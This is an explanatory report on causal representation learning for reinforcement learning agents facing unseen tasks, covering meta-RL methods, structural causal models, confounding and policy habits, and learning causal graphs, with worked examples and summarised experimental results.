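# Causal Representation Learning for Generalisation to Unseen Tasks in Reinforcement Learning

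## Background: tasks, adaptation and causal graphs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. An agent that does well on the problems it trained on often fails on a slightly different one. One reason is that it relies on an association that held only in training. Causal representation learning is a family of methods for extracting from raw data the variables that correspond to real causes, and often also a diagram of which variables affect which. Researchers have applied these methods to reinforcement learning in the hope that building causal structure into an agent's model of the world, or into its summary of the current problem, will help it handle problems it was not trained on.

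Causal representation learning for reinforcement learning builds on the mathematics of sequential decisions and on Judea Pearl's theory of cause and effect, which uses equations and graphs.

### Tasks as Markov decision processes

The standard model of a sequential decision problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, however the agent got there. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Learning aims at the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

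J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1.

In this report, a task is one such MDP, and an agent faces a distribution of them. In *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) use the example of a robot chef that has to work in a new kitchen. The layout and appliances differ from house to house, while the robot's arms and purpose stay the same. They note that, in practice, tasks usually share their states and actions and differ in the rewards, the transitions or the starting states. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives small examples in a grid world. The transitions change if obstacles that used to stand still begin to move, and the rewards change if the penalty for hitting an obstacle drops from 10 to 1.

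### Adapting to a new task

Learning every task from scratch takes a lot of experience. Beck and colleagues estimate that a standard algorithm needs hundreds of thousands of interactions even for the toy problem of finding an unknown goal on a circle. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) does most of the learning in advance. An outer loop trains on many tasks to produce an inner loop, a procedure that takes a little experience from a new task and returns a policy for it.

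One of the two main routes uses gradients, and its inner loop is ordinary learning from a good starting point. The best-known method, MAML (Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning), starts a new task with weights φ₀, collects some data and takes a gradient step φ₁ = φ₀ + α∇J(φ₀), where α is the step size. The outer loop adjusts φ₀ so that policies earn high returns after that step.

Context-based adaptation keeps the weights fixed at test time. A network called the context encoder maps the transitions that the agent has recorded so far (the context) to a vector z, the task representation. The policy takes z as an extra input and becomes π(a | s, z). In RL², an early method of this type, the hidden state of a recurrent network serves as z. A current method that developed from this approach is in-context reinforcement learning, which *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025)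 describes as adaptation that happens entirely inside the context of a sequence model.

Much of the later work follows the pattern of PEARL, which Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still ranks PEARL as the landmark method of its kind.

1. The agent has no context yet, so it samples z from a standard normal distribution and acts by π(a | s, z) for a whole episode. The sample amounts to a guess at what the task is.
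2. It adds every transition (s, a, r, s′) from that episode to the context.
3. The encoder turns each transition into a Gaussian distribution over z and multiplies the Gaussians together. If one transition suggests z = 0 and another z = 2, each with variance 1, the product has mean 1 and variance ½, so the guess sharpens as evidence comes in. The order of the transitions makes no difference.
4. The agent samples a new z from the sharper distribution, acts for another episode and goes back to step 2.

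Rakelly and colleagues tested PEARL on simulated robots and measured its performance after two such episodes. PEARL needed 20 to 100 times less training experience than earlier meta-RL methods, and its final performance was 50 to 100% better in five of the six task families.

The information in z depends on the training signal. In PEARL, the encoder learns from the errors of the critic, a network that estimates future return, and a penalty keeps the distribution of z close to a standard normal so that z cannot simply memorise the context. Rakelly and colleagues found that this worked better than training z to reconstruct states and rewards. But nothing in the training signal favours representing different causes separately, so z may mix any information from the transitions that helps to predict return.

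### When all the data come from a recording

Running a half-trained policy on a real machine can be slow, expensive or dangerous. Offline meta-RL avoids this by training only on recorded data, with a fixed dataset for each training task that a behaviour policy collected beforehand. The behaviour policy is often trained by reinforcement learning too. In their experiments, *CausalCOMRL* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) and *CATAL* (Cong, Yu and Lan, 2026) trained a separate agent on each task with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, and saved the trajectories it produced during training.

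Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models*, identify two difficulties. First, the recordings cover only some states and actions, so the learner can overrate an untried action and cannot correct the error by trying it. Second, the context comes from the behaviour policies during training but, in their setup, from the agent's own exploration at test time, and the two may differ considerably. Rakelly and colleagues had already found a hint of this second problem in PEARL, whose performance dropped significantly when they trained the encoder on context from the agent's whole history, including data from old policies.

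Zhang et al. and Cong et al. pose the problem differently, giving the agent recorded transitions from the test task as well. This makes the test easier, because the same procedure produces the context in training and testing.

### Structural causal models

For the causal half of the subject, Cong and colleagues offer a convenient example. A robot has to reach a target over ground of varying friction. Friction affects how the robot moves, and the location of the target affects the reward. Reduced to a line, with position x, push a, friction μ, target g and a small random disturbance u, the example comes down to two equations (a simplification for illustration):

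x′ = x + (1 − μ)a + u

r = −|x′ − g|

If the robot starts at 0 and pushes with a = 1 on ground with μ = 0.2, with no disturbance, it ends up at 0.8. With the target at 2, its reward is −1.2. On rougher ground with μ = 0.5, it only reaches 0.5 and its reward is −1.5. If μ stays at 0.2 and the target moves to 1, the robot still ends up at 0.8, but its reward is −0.2.

Equations like these make up a structural causal model. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) defines such a model as having a set of variables of interest, a set of noise variables for everything outside the model, a probability distribution over the noise, and one equation per variable of interest that computes it from its direct causes and its noise. The causal graph shows only the dependencies, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. In the example, arrows run from x, a and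 μ to x′, and from x′ and g to r. No arrow runs from μ to r because friction affects the reward only through where the robot ends up.

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) argue in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* that every standard reinforcement learning problem contains such a model, whether or not anyone writes it down.

### Observing and intervening

An intervention sets a variable from outside the model. It removes the equation that normally determines the variable, along with every arrow into the variable, and leaves all other equations unchanged. Setting an action to a in this way is written do(a). When an action is only observed, its usual equation still holds, so the action also provides evidence about its causes.

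The difference matters when there is a confounder, a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, take the case of a doctor who prescribes aggressive treatment when a patient seems gravely ill. Severity u affects both the treatment a and the outcome R, and the records do not contain it. The expected outcome then has two versions:

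observing: E[R | s, a] = Σᵤ E[R | s, a, u] P(u | s, a)

intervening: E[R | s, do(a)] = Σᵤ E[R | s, a, u] P(u | s)

Only the last factor differs. The observational distribution weights each severity by how common it is among patients who got treatment a, while the interventional distribution weights it by how common it is among all patients in state s.

An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Half the patients are severe cases, of whom 40% recover with the treatment and 20% without it. Of the mild cases, 90% recover with it and 80% without, so the treatment helps both groups. But the doctors give it to 90% of the severe cases and only 10% of the mild ones, so the records show 45% recovery among the treated and 74% among the untreated. Treating everybody would give 65% recovery and treating nobody 50%, but a learner that relied on the records would choose to treat nobody.

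An agent that chooses its own actions from what it observes is fairly well placed to learn their effects, because no hidden variable influences its choices. Learning effects from recorded actions requires a further condition, which *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) states for world models, which predict the next state from the current state and action. If the recorded actions were random, or if the state in the model includes every common cause of action and outcome, the prediction also gives the effect of setting the action, provided the data contain each action often enough in each state. Otherwise, the prediction holds only while the policy that produced the data continues to choose the actions.

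Selecting data by a common effect of two variables can create a correlation between them even if they have no causal connection. Suppose friction is high in half of the robot's runs and the target is far away in half, independently of each other, and a run is slow if either is the case. Over all runs, the target's distance is unrelated to friction. But among the slow runs, friction is always high when the target is near, and high only half the time when the target is far. Filtering recordings by how well the run went, or giving a network a variable that two others jointly affect, can create such a correlation by accident.

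### Few mechanisms change at a time

When the friction changed in the robot example, one equation changed and the other stayed the same. Causal methods for new tasks depend on this being typical. This assumption is called the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, where a mechanism is the process that produces one variable from its direct causes. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) formulates it as the assumption that when a distribution shifts, only a subset of the mechanisms has changed. *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (2021) credits the hypothesis to a 2021 paper by Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues.

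*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) uses an experiment to explain why a change can affect one causal mechanism and leave another intact. A child picks a start position X, and an apparatus measures a speed Y. Replacing the child with an older one who picks higher positions is a single action, and it changes P(X) but not P(Y | X). To change P(Y) but not P(X | Y), someone would have to replace the child and also adjust the apparatus so that the two changes match exactly, which hardly ever happens by chance.

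A model that follows the causal arrows needs updating only where something changed, while a model that factors the same data in another way generally needs refitting as a whole, according to *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024). If a model of the robot predicts the position from the push and then the reward from the position, new friction makes only the first prediction wrong. If it instead predicts the reward from the push and then the position from the reward, new friction generally makes both wrong. Some methods build on this by storing task-specific information in a small vector, the change factor θ, and re-estimating only that vector.

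Researchers mostly assume that only a few mechanisms change between tasks, without testing whether this is true. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026), for instance, uses a prior that makes each mechanism unlikely to shift in a new domain. Whether a change is sparse also depends on what is counted. *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (2026) assumes that only a few entries in the transition and reward tables change between one deployment and the next. A change in friction would violate that assumption because it alters the result of nearly every push, even though it changes only one mechanism. A task that changes a robot's mass, damping and friction all at once is not obviously sparse by either measure.

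### Three kinds of unseen task

Most experiments in this field use four simulated robots. Half-Cheetah has to run at a target speed, Ant has to walk in a target direction, and Hopper and the two-legged Walker have to move forward as fast as they can. Half-Cheetah's reward is usually a penalty for missing the target speed, so its returns are negative and values nearer zero are better.

Tasks for these robots differ in the target or in physical properties such as mass and friction, so a test task can be new in different ways. The numbers below, from Cong and colleagues, are multiples of the robot's default mass and friction.

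| Kind of unseen task | Training tasks | Test task |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out: from the same distribution as the training tasks | mass between 1.0 and 1.2 | mass 1.15 |
| Recombined: familiar values in a new combination | mass 1.0 with friction 0.3; mass 1.2 with friction 0.5 | mass 1.0 with friction 0.5 |
| Out-of-range: a value beyond those in training | mass between 1.0 and 1.2 | mass 1.3 |

Held-out tasks are the mildest of the three, but agents can fail them too. *A Brief Look at Generalization in Visual Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2020) trained RL² on two video games with computer-generated levels and tested it on new levels from the same generator. Closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 training levels. With the few hundred that the benchmark's designers recommended, a large gap remained in one game. The gap was smaller in the other,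 but only because the agent also scored low on the training levels.

Recombined tasks pose a problem that more data of the same kind cannot solve. Suppose the robot's top speed is 5 in the first training task of the table's middle row and 4 in the second. A model in which speed depends only on mass and a model in which it depends only on friction both fit these tasks perfectly, but for the test task the first predicts 5 and the second predicts 4. *AnyGoal* (2026) argues more generally that two mechanisms can agree on every transition in the training data and disagree on a new combination, so recombination needs extra structure that separates the variables a mechanism uses from those that are merely present. A causal graph provides this structure, and one would expect it to help most on recombined tasks.

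A causal graph is less promising for tasks outside the training range. The agent can learn from a graph that mass affects motion, but not how motion changes with mass beyond the values in the data. According to Beck and colleagues, gradient-based adaptation has an advantage here, because under certain conditions MAML can keep learning on any task, whereas a network like RL² trained on a narrow range of tasks may not transfer beyond it.

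The literature uses "out-of-distribution" (OOD) for several of these situations. Beck and colleagues apply it to test distributions that do not overlap with the training distribution. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it for two settings, one with mismatched distributions and one with subtasks. *Task-Aware Virtual Training* (2025) describes an earlier method that prepares an agent for "OOD" tasks by blending the representations of training tasks. Depending on one parameter, the blends lie only between the training tasks or also beyond them. Cong and colleagues reserve the term for out-of-range tasks. Zhang and colleagues drew 20 training tasks and 20 test tasks from one distribution and labelled the test tasks "OOD". Gains in their "OOD" results are therefore gains on held-out tasks, and should be compared with the results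 that Cong and colleagues report as "in-distribution".

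## How spurious correlations mislead an agent

A hidden common cause can distort what an agent learns from its observations, just as the severity of an illness distorts the evidence in treatment records. Agents also create spurious correlations by repeating the same behaviour, and so do training procedures that mix many tasks.

### A hidden common cause

Suppose a hidden condition holds in half of a robot's runs, for example that the ground is firm. On firm ground, the robot's body tilts forward with probability 0.9 and the run ends in a reward with probability 0.9. On soft ground, both probabilities are 0.1. The tilt itself does nothing. The causal graph of this invented example is

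tilt ← hidden condition → reward

A tilting robot is probably on firm ground, with probability (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9. Tilt therefore predicts reward:

P(reward | tilt) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If the agent tilts the body on purpose, the arrow from the ground to the tilt disappears and the tilt says nothing about the ground any more:

P(reward | do(tilt)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

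In a new task, the link between ground and tilt may reverse, for example because the robot carries its load at the back and tips forward on soft ground. A tilting robot is now on firm ground with probability 0.1, so P(reward | tilt) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. P(reward | do(tilt)) is still 0.5, because only how the ground affects the tilt has changed.

An agent can go wrong here in two ways. It can tilt on purpose, but it soon learns by trial and error that this is useless. It can also use the tilt as a sign, for example to decide whether to press on or turn back. This is sensible during training because the tilt really is evidence about the ground, and further training on the same tasks would give the agent no reason to stop. Relying on the tilt becomes a mistake only when the link between tilt and ground changes.

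*Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Caron, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2025) simulates such a problem. An agent pulls a lever that moves a door, and a light indicates the door's state. The reward depends only on the door, so the graph is light ← door → reward. The maximum reward is 0.1 per step, or about 20 per 200-step episode. With the light working as in training, soft actor-critic and a model-based agent both earned 18.6. With the light stuck at zero, they earned 17.6 and 17.0 respectively, and with its reading reversed, only 9.6 and 1.3, although both agents could see the door throughout. The model-based agent lost more because its learned reward model used the light, and it then trained on simulated episodes from that model. A third agent first tested which variables remain dependent once the others are known, then dropped the light from its reward model. It earned 19.1 both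 with the light working and with it stuck.

da Costa Cunha and colleagues got rid of the shortcut by hand. They gave a policy only the four features that mattered and withheld eight spurious ones, so replacing the spurious features with noise at test time could not affect it. This shows what causal knowledge is worth to an agent that has it, but the experimenters supplied the knowledge.

The problem is worse when the common cause affects the recorded actions. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a learner that studies a strong player's games of Pong. The player sees the whole screen, but the learner sees only its immediate surroundings. The opponent's position affects both the player's shot and the point (shot ← opponent's position → point), but the learner can't see it, so shots to the centre look more effective than they are. In Atari games, adding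 demonstrations confounded in this way to the training of DQN, a standard algorithm that learns the values of actions from stored experience, made it learn worse. *Towards an Information Theoretic Framework of Context-Based Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains a related problem in offline meta-RL, where a context encoder can learn to recognise the behaviour policy instead of the task.

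### Training against shifts in the hidden cause

An agent might also prepare for changes in a hidden cause without observing it. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) was an early proposal to do this. Its example is a self-driving car that meets heavy traffic by day and light traffic by night. Brightness and traffic do not affect each other, but hidden causes such as human activity link them. A special event can still fill the roads at night.

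In Ding and colleagues' model, a hidden variable c affects each dimension of the next state, s′ᵢ ~ Pᵢ(· | s, a, c), but not the reward. The agent maximises its return under the worst distribution of c within a distance σ of the training distribution. Ordinary robust reinforcement learning instead lets the transition probabilities themselves vary in any direction within some distance. A small distance excludes the busy night road, while a large one makes the agent prepare for many situations that never happen. Ding and colleagues proved that for large shifts in c (σ above ½), there are problems in which their robust policy's worst-case return is at least T/8 higher than that of any ordinary robust policy, where T is both the number of steps and the highest possible return.

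Since c is hidden, their algorithm, RSC-SAC, imitates its shifts:

1. It selects a share of the transitions in a training batch.
2. In each of these, it picks one state variable at random and overwrites it with the value from another transition, one that differs as much as possible in this variable and as little as possible in the rest. A busy daytime scene might get the brightness of night.
3. A learned model predicts the next state and reward for the altered state. The model contains a causal graph, and a penalty on arrows removes unnecessary inputs.
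4. Soft actor-critic (SAC) trains on the mixture of real and altered transitions.

Ding and colleagues built eight tasks in driving and robot-arm simulators, each with a correlation that changes at test time. Rewards are scaled so that plain SAC scores 1 in the training environment.

| Task | In training | At test | SAC | RSC-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | busy by day, empty in the evening | swapped | 0.56 | 0.99 |
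| Behavior | the other car accelerates | it brakes | 0.13 | 1.02 |
| Crossing | pedestrians cross on green | they cross on red | 0.81 | 1.04 |
| CarType | slow trucks, fast motorcycles | swapped | 0.63 | 1.03 |
| Lift | green cube on the left, red on the right | swapped | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Stack | cube and plate on the same side | opposite sides | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| Wipe | shape of the dirt matches the cube's side | swapped | 0.16 | 0.85 |
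| Door | low handle when near, high when far | swapped | 0.08 | 0.61 |

The average over the eight tasks is 0.40 for SAC and 0.91 for RSC-SAC, which also scored at least 0.92 in every training environment. Methods that add noise to the state sometimes did worse than no protection. In Crossing, for example, training with Gaussian noise scored 0.47. In Behavior, removing the graph lowered RSC-SAC's score from 1.02 to 0.51, and removing the overwriting step alone lowered it to 0.66. Adding a sparsity penalty to plain SAC helped when the misleading variable was irrelevant to the task, like the colour of the cube, but had no effect when both variables mattered.

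Most of these test environments are recombined tasks, and the overwriting step produces the same kind of recombination. The results are therefore strong evidence about this kind of shift but little evidence about values outside the training range. The states were also lists of 12 to 110 variables, not images. Overwriting a variable can break a real dependency as well as a spurious one, and when the algorithm altered more than 80% of the data, performance dropped in both the training and test environments.

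### Habits that make observations predict reward

No hidden cause in the environment is necessary for a spurious correlation. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, describe one that the agent's own policy creates, and call it policy confounding. In their main example, an agent at the entrance of a maze sees a green or a purple signal, once. It earns +1 for reaching the goal of that colour at the far end and −1 for reaching the other, and each step costs 0.1. The agent can remember the signal. But once it has settled on an upper path for green and a lower path for purple, it no longer needs to, because its location gives the signal away. The graph has acquired a new route:

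signal → first action → location

The signal still determines which goal pays, so it is now a common cause of location and reward. In general, a representation Φ(s), meaning the part of the state that the network uses, is confounded if observing it and setting it lead to different predictions:

R(Φ(s), a) ≠ R(do(Φ(s)), a)

An agent that reaches the green goal by following its habit always earns +1. If something else puts it there, it earns +1 or −1, depending on the signal.

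Trial and error does not prevent an agent from relying on spurious correlations. An agent that chooses its own actions is intervening on them, so it learns their effects correctly. But as Deng and colleagues explain, this does not tell it which features of the state the outcome depends on. In the maze, nobody sets the location independently of the signal. Some runs from the early, random phase of training do separate the two, but an on-policy method discards them because it learns only from what its current policy does. As the policy settles, every batch contains the same few paths, and the network can stop relying on the signal.

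Suau and colleagues tested this by adding ice that pushes the agent from the upper path to the lower and vice versa. PPO, an on-policy algorithm, at first improved both with and without the ice. Its return on the icy version then fell, while its return in training stayed high. DQN, which replays old experience, remained optimal in both versions with a memory of 100,000 steps but declined with a memory of 10,000. Keeping 10% of its actions random fixed this. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones also worked in the maze, but not in Key2Door, a corridor where the agent must fetch a key before opening a door.

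The result for PPO turned out to depend on a detail. Policy-gradient methods make each sampled action more or less likely in proportion to a weight. That weight can be the action value Q(s, a), which is the expected return after the action, or the advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which subtracts the average value V of the state under the current policy. Textbooks justify the subtraction by its lower variance. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, showed that it also counteracts policy confounding. If V sees only Φ(s), then

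A(s, a) = (1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) × (Q(s, a) − Q̃)

where P(s, a | Φ(s)) is the share of this state and action among all visits that look the same to the network, and Q̃ is the average value of the others. The more common a pair is, the smaller its weight.

Key2Door has numbers for this. The door pays 1 with the key and 0 without it. Training episodes start near the key, so an agent next to the door, at location 6, nearly always has it. Suppose the network sees only the location:

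| Policy | Chance of having the key at location 6 | Moving right with the key: Q, A | Moving right without the key: Q, A |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 0.832 | 1, 0.305 | 0, −0.695 |
| 90% optimal actions | 0.999 | 1, 0.006 | 0, −0.994 |

For the random policy, moving right with the key makes up 0.832 × 0.5 = 0.416 of all cases at location 6, and the other cases have an average value of 0.477. The advantage of moving right with the key is therefore 0.584 × 0.523 = 0.305. With Q as the weight, every successful walk to the door reinforces moving right at full strength, while the rare failure has weight 0 and so doesn't correct the policy. When the advantage is the weight instead, successful walks hardly reinforce the habit of moving right any more, and a failure counts almost fully.

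Subtracting V does not change the exact gradient, so this effect arises only because training uses small samples. Suau trained PPO and a simpler algorithm, REINFORCE, in three grid worlds, weighting the gradient by either Q or the advantage, with ten random seeds each. Agents trained with the advantage did well both in training and when something forced them off their usual path, but those trained with Q failed when forced off the path. In the maze, the agent trained with Q eventually ignored the signal everywhere except at the entrance.

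Most PPO implementations already use the advantage, but they normalise it within each batch. When Suau normalised it, the benefit disappeared, which probably explains why PPO had failed in the earlier study. Larger batches partly made up for using Q in two of the three grid worlds but had little effect in the maze. Suau and colleagues had designed all three environments to expose the problem, and Suau draws no conclusion about more complex ones. Still, changing the weighting was enough to make the agent rely on the right variable again, without a causal graph.

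### When one task's factor stands for success in another

Meta-learning adds a source of spurious correlation, because a single model learns from many tasks at once. In *Hacking Task Confounder in Meta-Learning*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in supervised learning, mainly image classification. In their graph, task i has its own causal factors Aᵢ, task j has Aⱼ, and the two may share others. The true arrows connect Aᵢ with the label Yᵢ and Aⱼ with Yⱼ. Joint training adds the false connections Aⱼ → Yᵢ and Aᵢ → Yⱼ, which they call task confounders.

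They prove this for two tasks with labels of ±1 and no shared factors. If the labels agree more or less often than chance, the best joint classifier gives weight to the other task's factors, and with limited data it does so even when they agree at chance level. A robot could make the same mistake. If all its training tasks with rough ground happened to have near targets, friction would predict where the target is, and the robot would stop short in its first task with rough ground and a distant target.

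To test whether tasks harm each other, Wang and colleagues sampled 400 tasks from miniImageNet, a collection of small image-classification problems, and used 300 for training and 100 for testing. They had MAML learn a test task with and without first learning a given training task, then divided the test task's loss with the training task by its loss without it. A ratio above 1 means the training task did harm. Such cases became rarer as training went on but never disappeared.

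Their remedy, MetaCRL, learns a set of separate factors, assigns each task a sparse selection of them, and requires the selection to work on two samples from the task. On miniImageNet, with one example per class, it raised MAML's accuracy from 33.2% to 41.6%. The best rival add-on reached 39.7%, a difference within the margin of error. On 300 tasks the researchers had selected for harmful transfer, MetaCRL gained 4.1 points, while no rival gained more than 0.4. MetaCRL evidently reduces interference between tasks, but it is less clear that its factors are causal, because both samples come from the same task and a shortcut that works on one will usually work on the other.

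A study of language models shows something similar in reinforcement learning. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. The model could search the web or run Python code, and it earned a reward for a correct final answer. In each training run, the researchers attached an irrelevant cue to all questions of one kind, which gives the graph

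cue ← kind of question → useful tool

They then gave the model mathematics problems with and without the cue. These are the shares of problems on which it searched the web after training with the cue on factual questions:

| Cue | DeepMath: without, with cue | GSM8K: without, with cue |
|---|---|---|
| label resembling a web-index entry | 2.7%, 22.6% | 0.9%, 40.1% |
| instruction on how to format the answer | 1.7%, 23.4% | 0.0%, 9.5% |
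| tag with the word "reference" | 1.8%, 9.5% | 1.2%, 21.3% |

The training problems came from DeepMath, while GSM8K is a separate set of school mathematics problems. In models trained without a cue, adding one changed the search rate by less than 2 points. Needless searching is easy to overlook because a model can ignore what it finds and still answer correctly. Accuracy on GSM8K was 83.0% with the web-index label and 84.4% without it. The formatting instruction reduced accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

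The effect did not occur in reverse: adding code-like cues to the mathematics problems in training hardly increased the use of Python on factual questions. Yang and colleagues think that a cue can become linked to a tool only after the model has learned to use that tool well. Accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while accuracy in mathematics barely moved. The meaning of the cue also matters, since code-like cues on factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points. The explanation based on competence is plausible but thinly supported, because it rests on one task that the model learned and one that it did not, with one random seed per run.

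Yang and colleagues found two remedies that worked. The first was to weaken the correlation, which they did for the formatting cue. Its effect on DeepMath was still 11.7 points when 80% of the questions with the cue were factual, but zero at 70%. The second was to deduct 0.5 from the reward for every tool call that a second language model judged unnecessary. This cut the effect of all three cues to 0.3 points or less with no general loss of accuracy. But the second model's instructions ruled out exactly the behaviour that the experiment measured, and for most spurious correlations nobody can write such a rule in advance.

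### Which faults a causal graph can remove

A correct causal graph fixes this problem when the agent observes the real cause but also relies on a variable that is only correlated with it. In the door problem, the graph has no arrow from the light to the reward, so the reward model ignores the light, and later changes in the light don't affect its predictions. The same applies to the colour of a cube or a cue in a prompt. Caron and colleagues prove that recorded transitions are enough to find the graph, provided no unobserved variable affects both an input and an outcome. If such a variable exists, the input and outcome remain dependent whatever else the agent takes into account, and a statistical test may indicate an arrow that does not exist.

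The data must also include cases where the correlated variables do not vary together. The light in the door problem is slightly noisy, so it does not always match the door. If it did, no method for learning which variables affect which could determine from the recordings alone which of the two earns the reward. Policy confounding typically produces this kind of perfect correlation. In the maze, a graph learned from varied behaviour would include the signal, but once the agent has settled on its two paths, location alone predicts the reward perfectly and a graph learned from those runs could leave the signal out. The agent needs data from before it settled on those paths, or new exploration. Likewise, if rough ground and near targets always occur together in training, somebody has to add tasks where they occur separately.

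When a hidden cause affects both recorded actions and their outcomes, the causal graph shows whether a correction is possible. Deng and colleagues list several options. If other recorded variables block the path through the hidden cause, the learner can adjust for them, as one would compare patients of equal severity. The learner can sometimes use measurements that reflect the hidden cause in its place. A third option is an instrument, a variable that affects the action but has no other connection with the outcome. For example, the distance to a specialist clinic may influence which treatment patients get without otherwise affecting their recovery.

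Where none of these is available, more recordings of the same kind do not help, because different models of the world fit them equally well but predict different effects for the action. Deng and colleagues describe a cautious approach by Pace and colleagues that penalises actions in proportion to how much these predictions differ. To find out what the action does, the agent has to try it or obtain data from someone who chose it without regard to the hidden cause.

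Rebalancing existing data can also reduce an agent's reliance on spurious correlations. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a real robot trained on demonstrations to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically otherwise. In the demonstrations, most horizontal pulls took place against a white background. With that background, the robot often pulled horizontally even when another book was stacked on top, causing that book to fall, and it succeeded in 44% of trials. A method called Cupid traced the failures to the demonstrations that had caused them, and rebalancing the dataset raised the success rate to 84%.

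## Learning which variables affect which

An agent can use a causal graph to keep a misleading variable out of its predictions, but it first has to learn the graph. This is easiest when the agent observes the state as a list of meaningful variables, such as positions and speeds. When it sees only images, it has to learn the variables as well.

### One masked equation per variable

An ordinary world model predicts the whole next state with a single network. A causal one usually has a separate equation for each state variable and another for the reward. In slightly simplified notation, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *AdaRL*, write the equation for state variable i as

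sᵢ′ = fᵢ(cᵢ ⊙ s, dᵢ · a, eᵢ ⊙ θ, noise)

The mask cᵢ has one entry, 0 or 1, for each state variable. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so a 0 removes a variable from the equation and a 1 keeps it. The masks dᵢ and eᵢ do the same for the action a and the change factor θ. Each 1 in a mask corresponds to an arrow in the causal graph.

Take an invented car with position p, speed v and a windscreen wiper w, which is 1 when on and 0 when off. The action a is the pedal, with negative values for braking. Apart from small disturbances,

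p′ = p + v

v′ = v + a

w′ = w

The masks for this car are:

| | p | v | w | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p′ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| v′ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| w′ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Five of the 12 possible arrows exist. A learner with no prior knowledge must choose among 2¹² = 4,096 graphs. If an arrow exists only in some tasks, Huang and colleagues keep it in the mask and use θ to switch it off in the others.

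All arrows run from a variable at one time step to a variable at the next, because an effect cannot come before its cause. In causal discovery without time order, the graphs X → Y → Z and X ← Y ← Z imply the same independences, so observational data cannot tell them apart. Time order fixes the direction of each arrow, so the learner only has to find out which pairs of variables are connected. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Efficient Causal Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Systematic Generalization*, conclude that purely observational data can identify such a graph. The graph also cannot contain cycles, so the learner needs no penalty against them.

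The argument assumes that no variable affects another within the same time step. If a sensor reads the car only once every ten seconds, then between two readings braking can change the speed, and the changed speed can affect the position. The graph then needs an arrow from the pedal to the position that it would not need if the readings were more frequent.

### Finding the masks

One way to decide whether to draw an arrow is to test for conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if neither helps to predict the other once the third is known. Suppose the driver turns the wiper on and brakes more when it rains. The wiper being on then predicts that the car will slow down. But among moments with the same speed and pedal position, it doesn't help to predict the next speed, so the graph needs no arrow from w to v′.

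Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Causal Structured World Models*, built an algorithm called FOCUS on such tests:

1. For each variable at time t and each variable at time t + 1, it tests whether the two are independent given the other variables at time t.
2. The test returns a p-value, which is low if a dependence as strong as the observed one would be unlikely between independent variables.
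3. Where the p-value is below a threshold, FOCUS puts a one in the mask.
4. It trains a world model with these masks, and an existing offline algorithm, MOPO, learns a policy from the model.

The test has to hold the other variables at time t fixed because they may be linked to both members of the pair, as the pedal is to the wiper and the next speed. It leaves out the other variables at time t + 1 because they may be common effects of the pair, and holding a common effect fixed can create a spurious correlation. With this rule, FOCUS tries only one set of variables for each pair in the car example, while a general-purpose method might try up to 32.

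FOCUS used about a million samples to classify 99.3% of the possible arrows correctly in a toy driving simulator whose true graph Zhu and colleagues had designed. Its test can detect dependences of any shape. Accuracy dropped to 62% with a test for linear dependence only, and was 65% when the test also held the variables at time t + 1 fixed.

Tests become less reliable as the number of variables grows. A robot with 30 state variables and 8 action variables has 1,140 possible arrows, and testing each one at a 5% threshold could add as many as 57 false arrows by chance.

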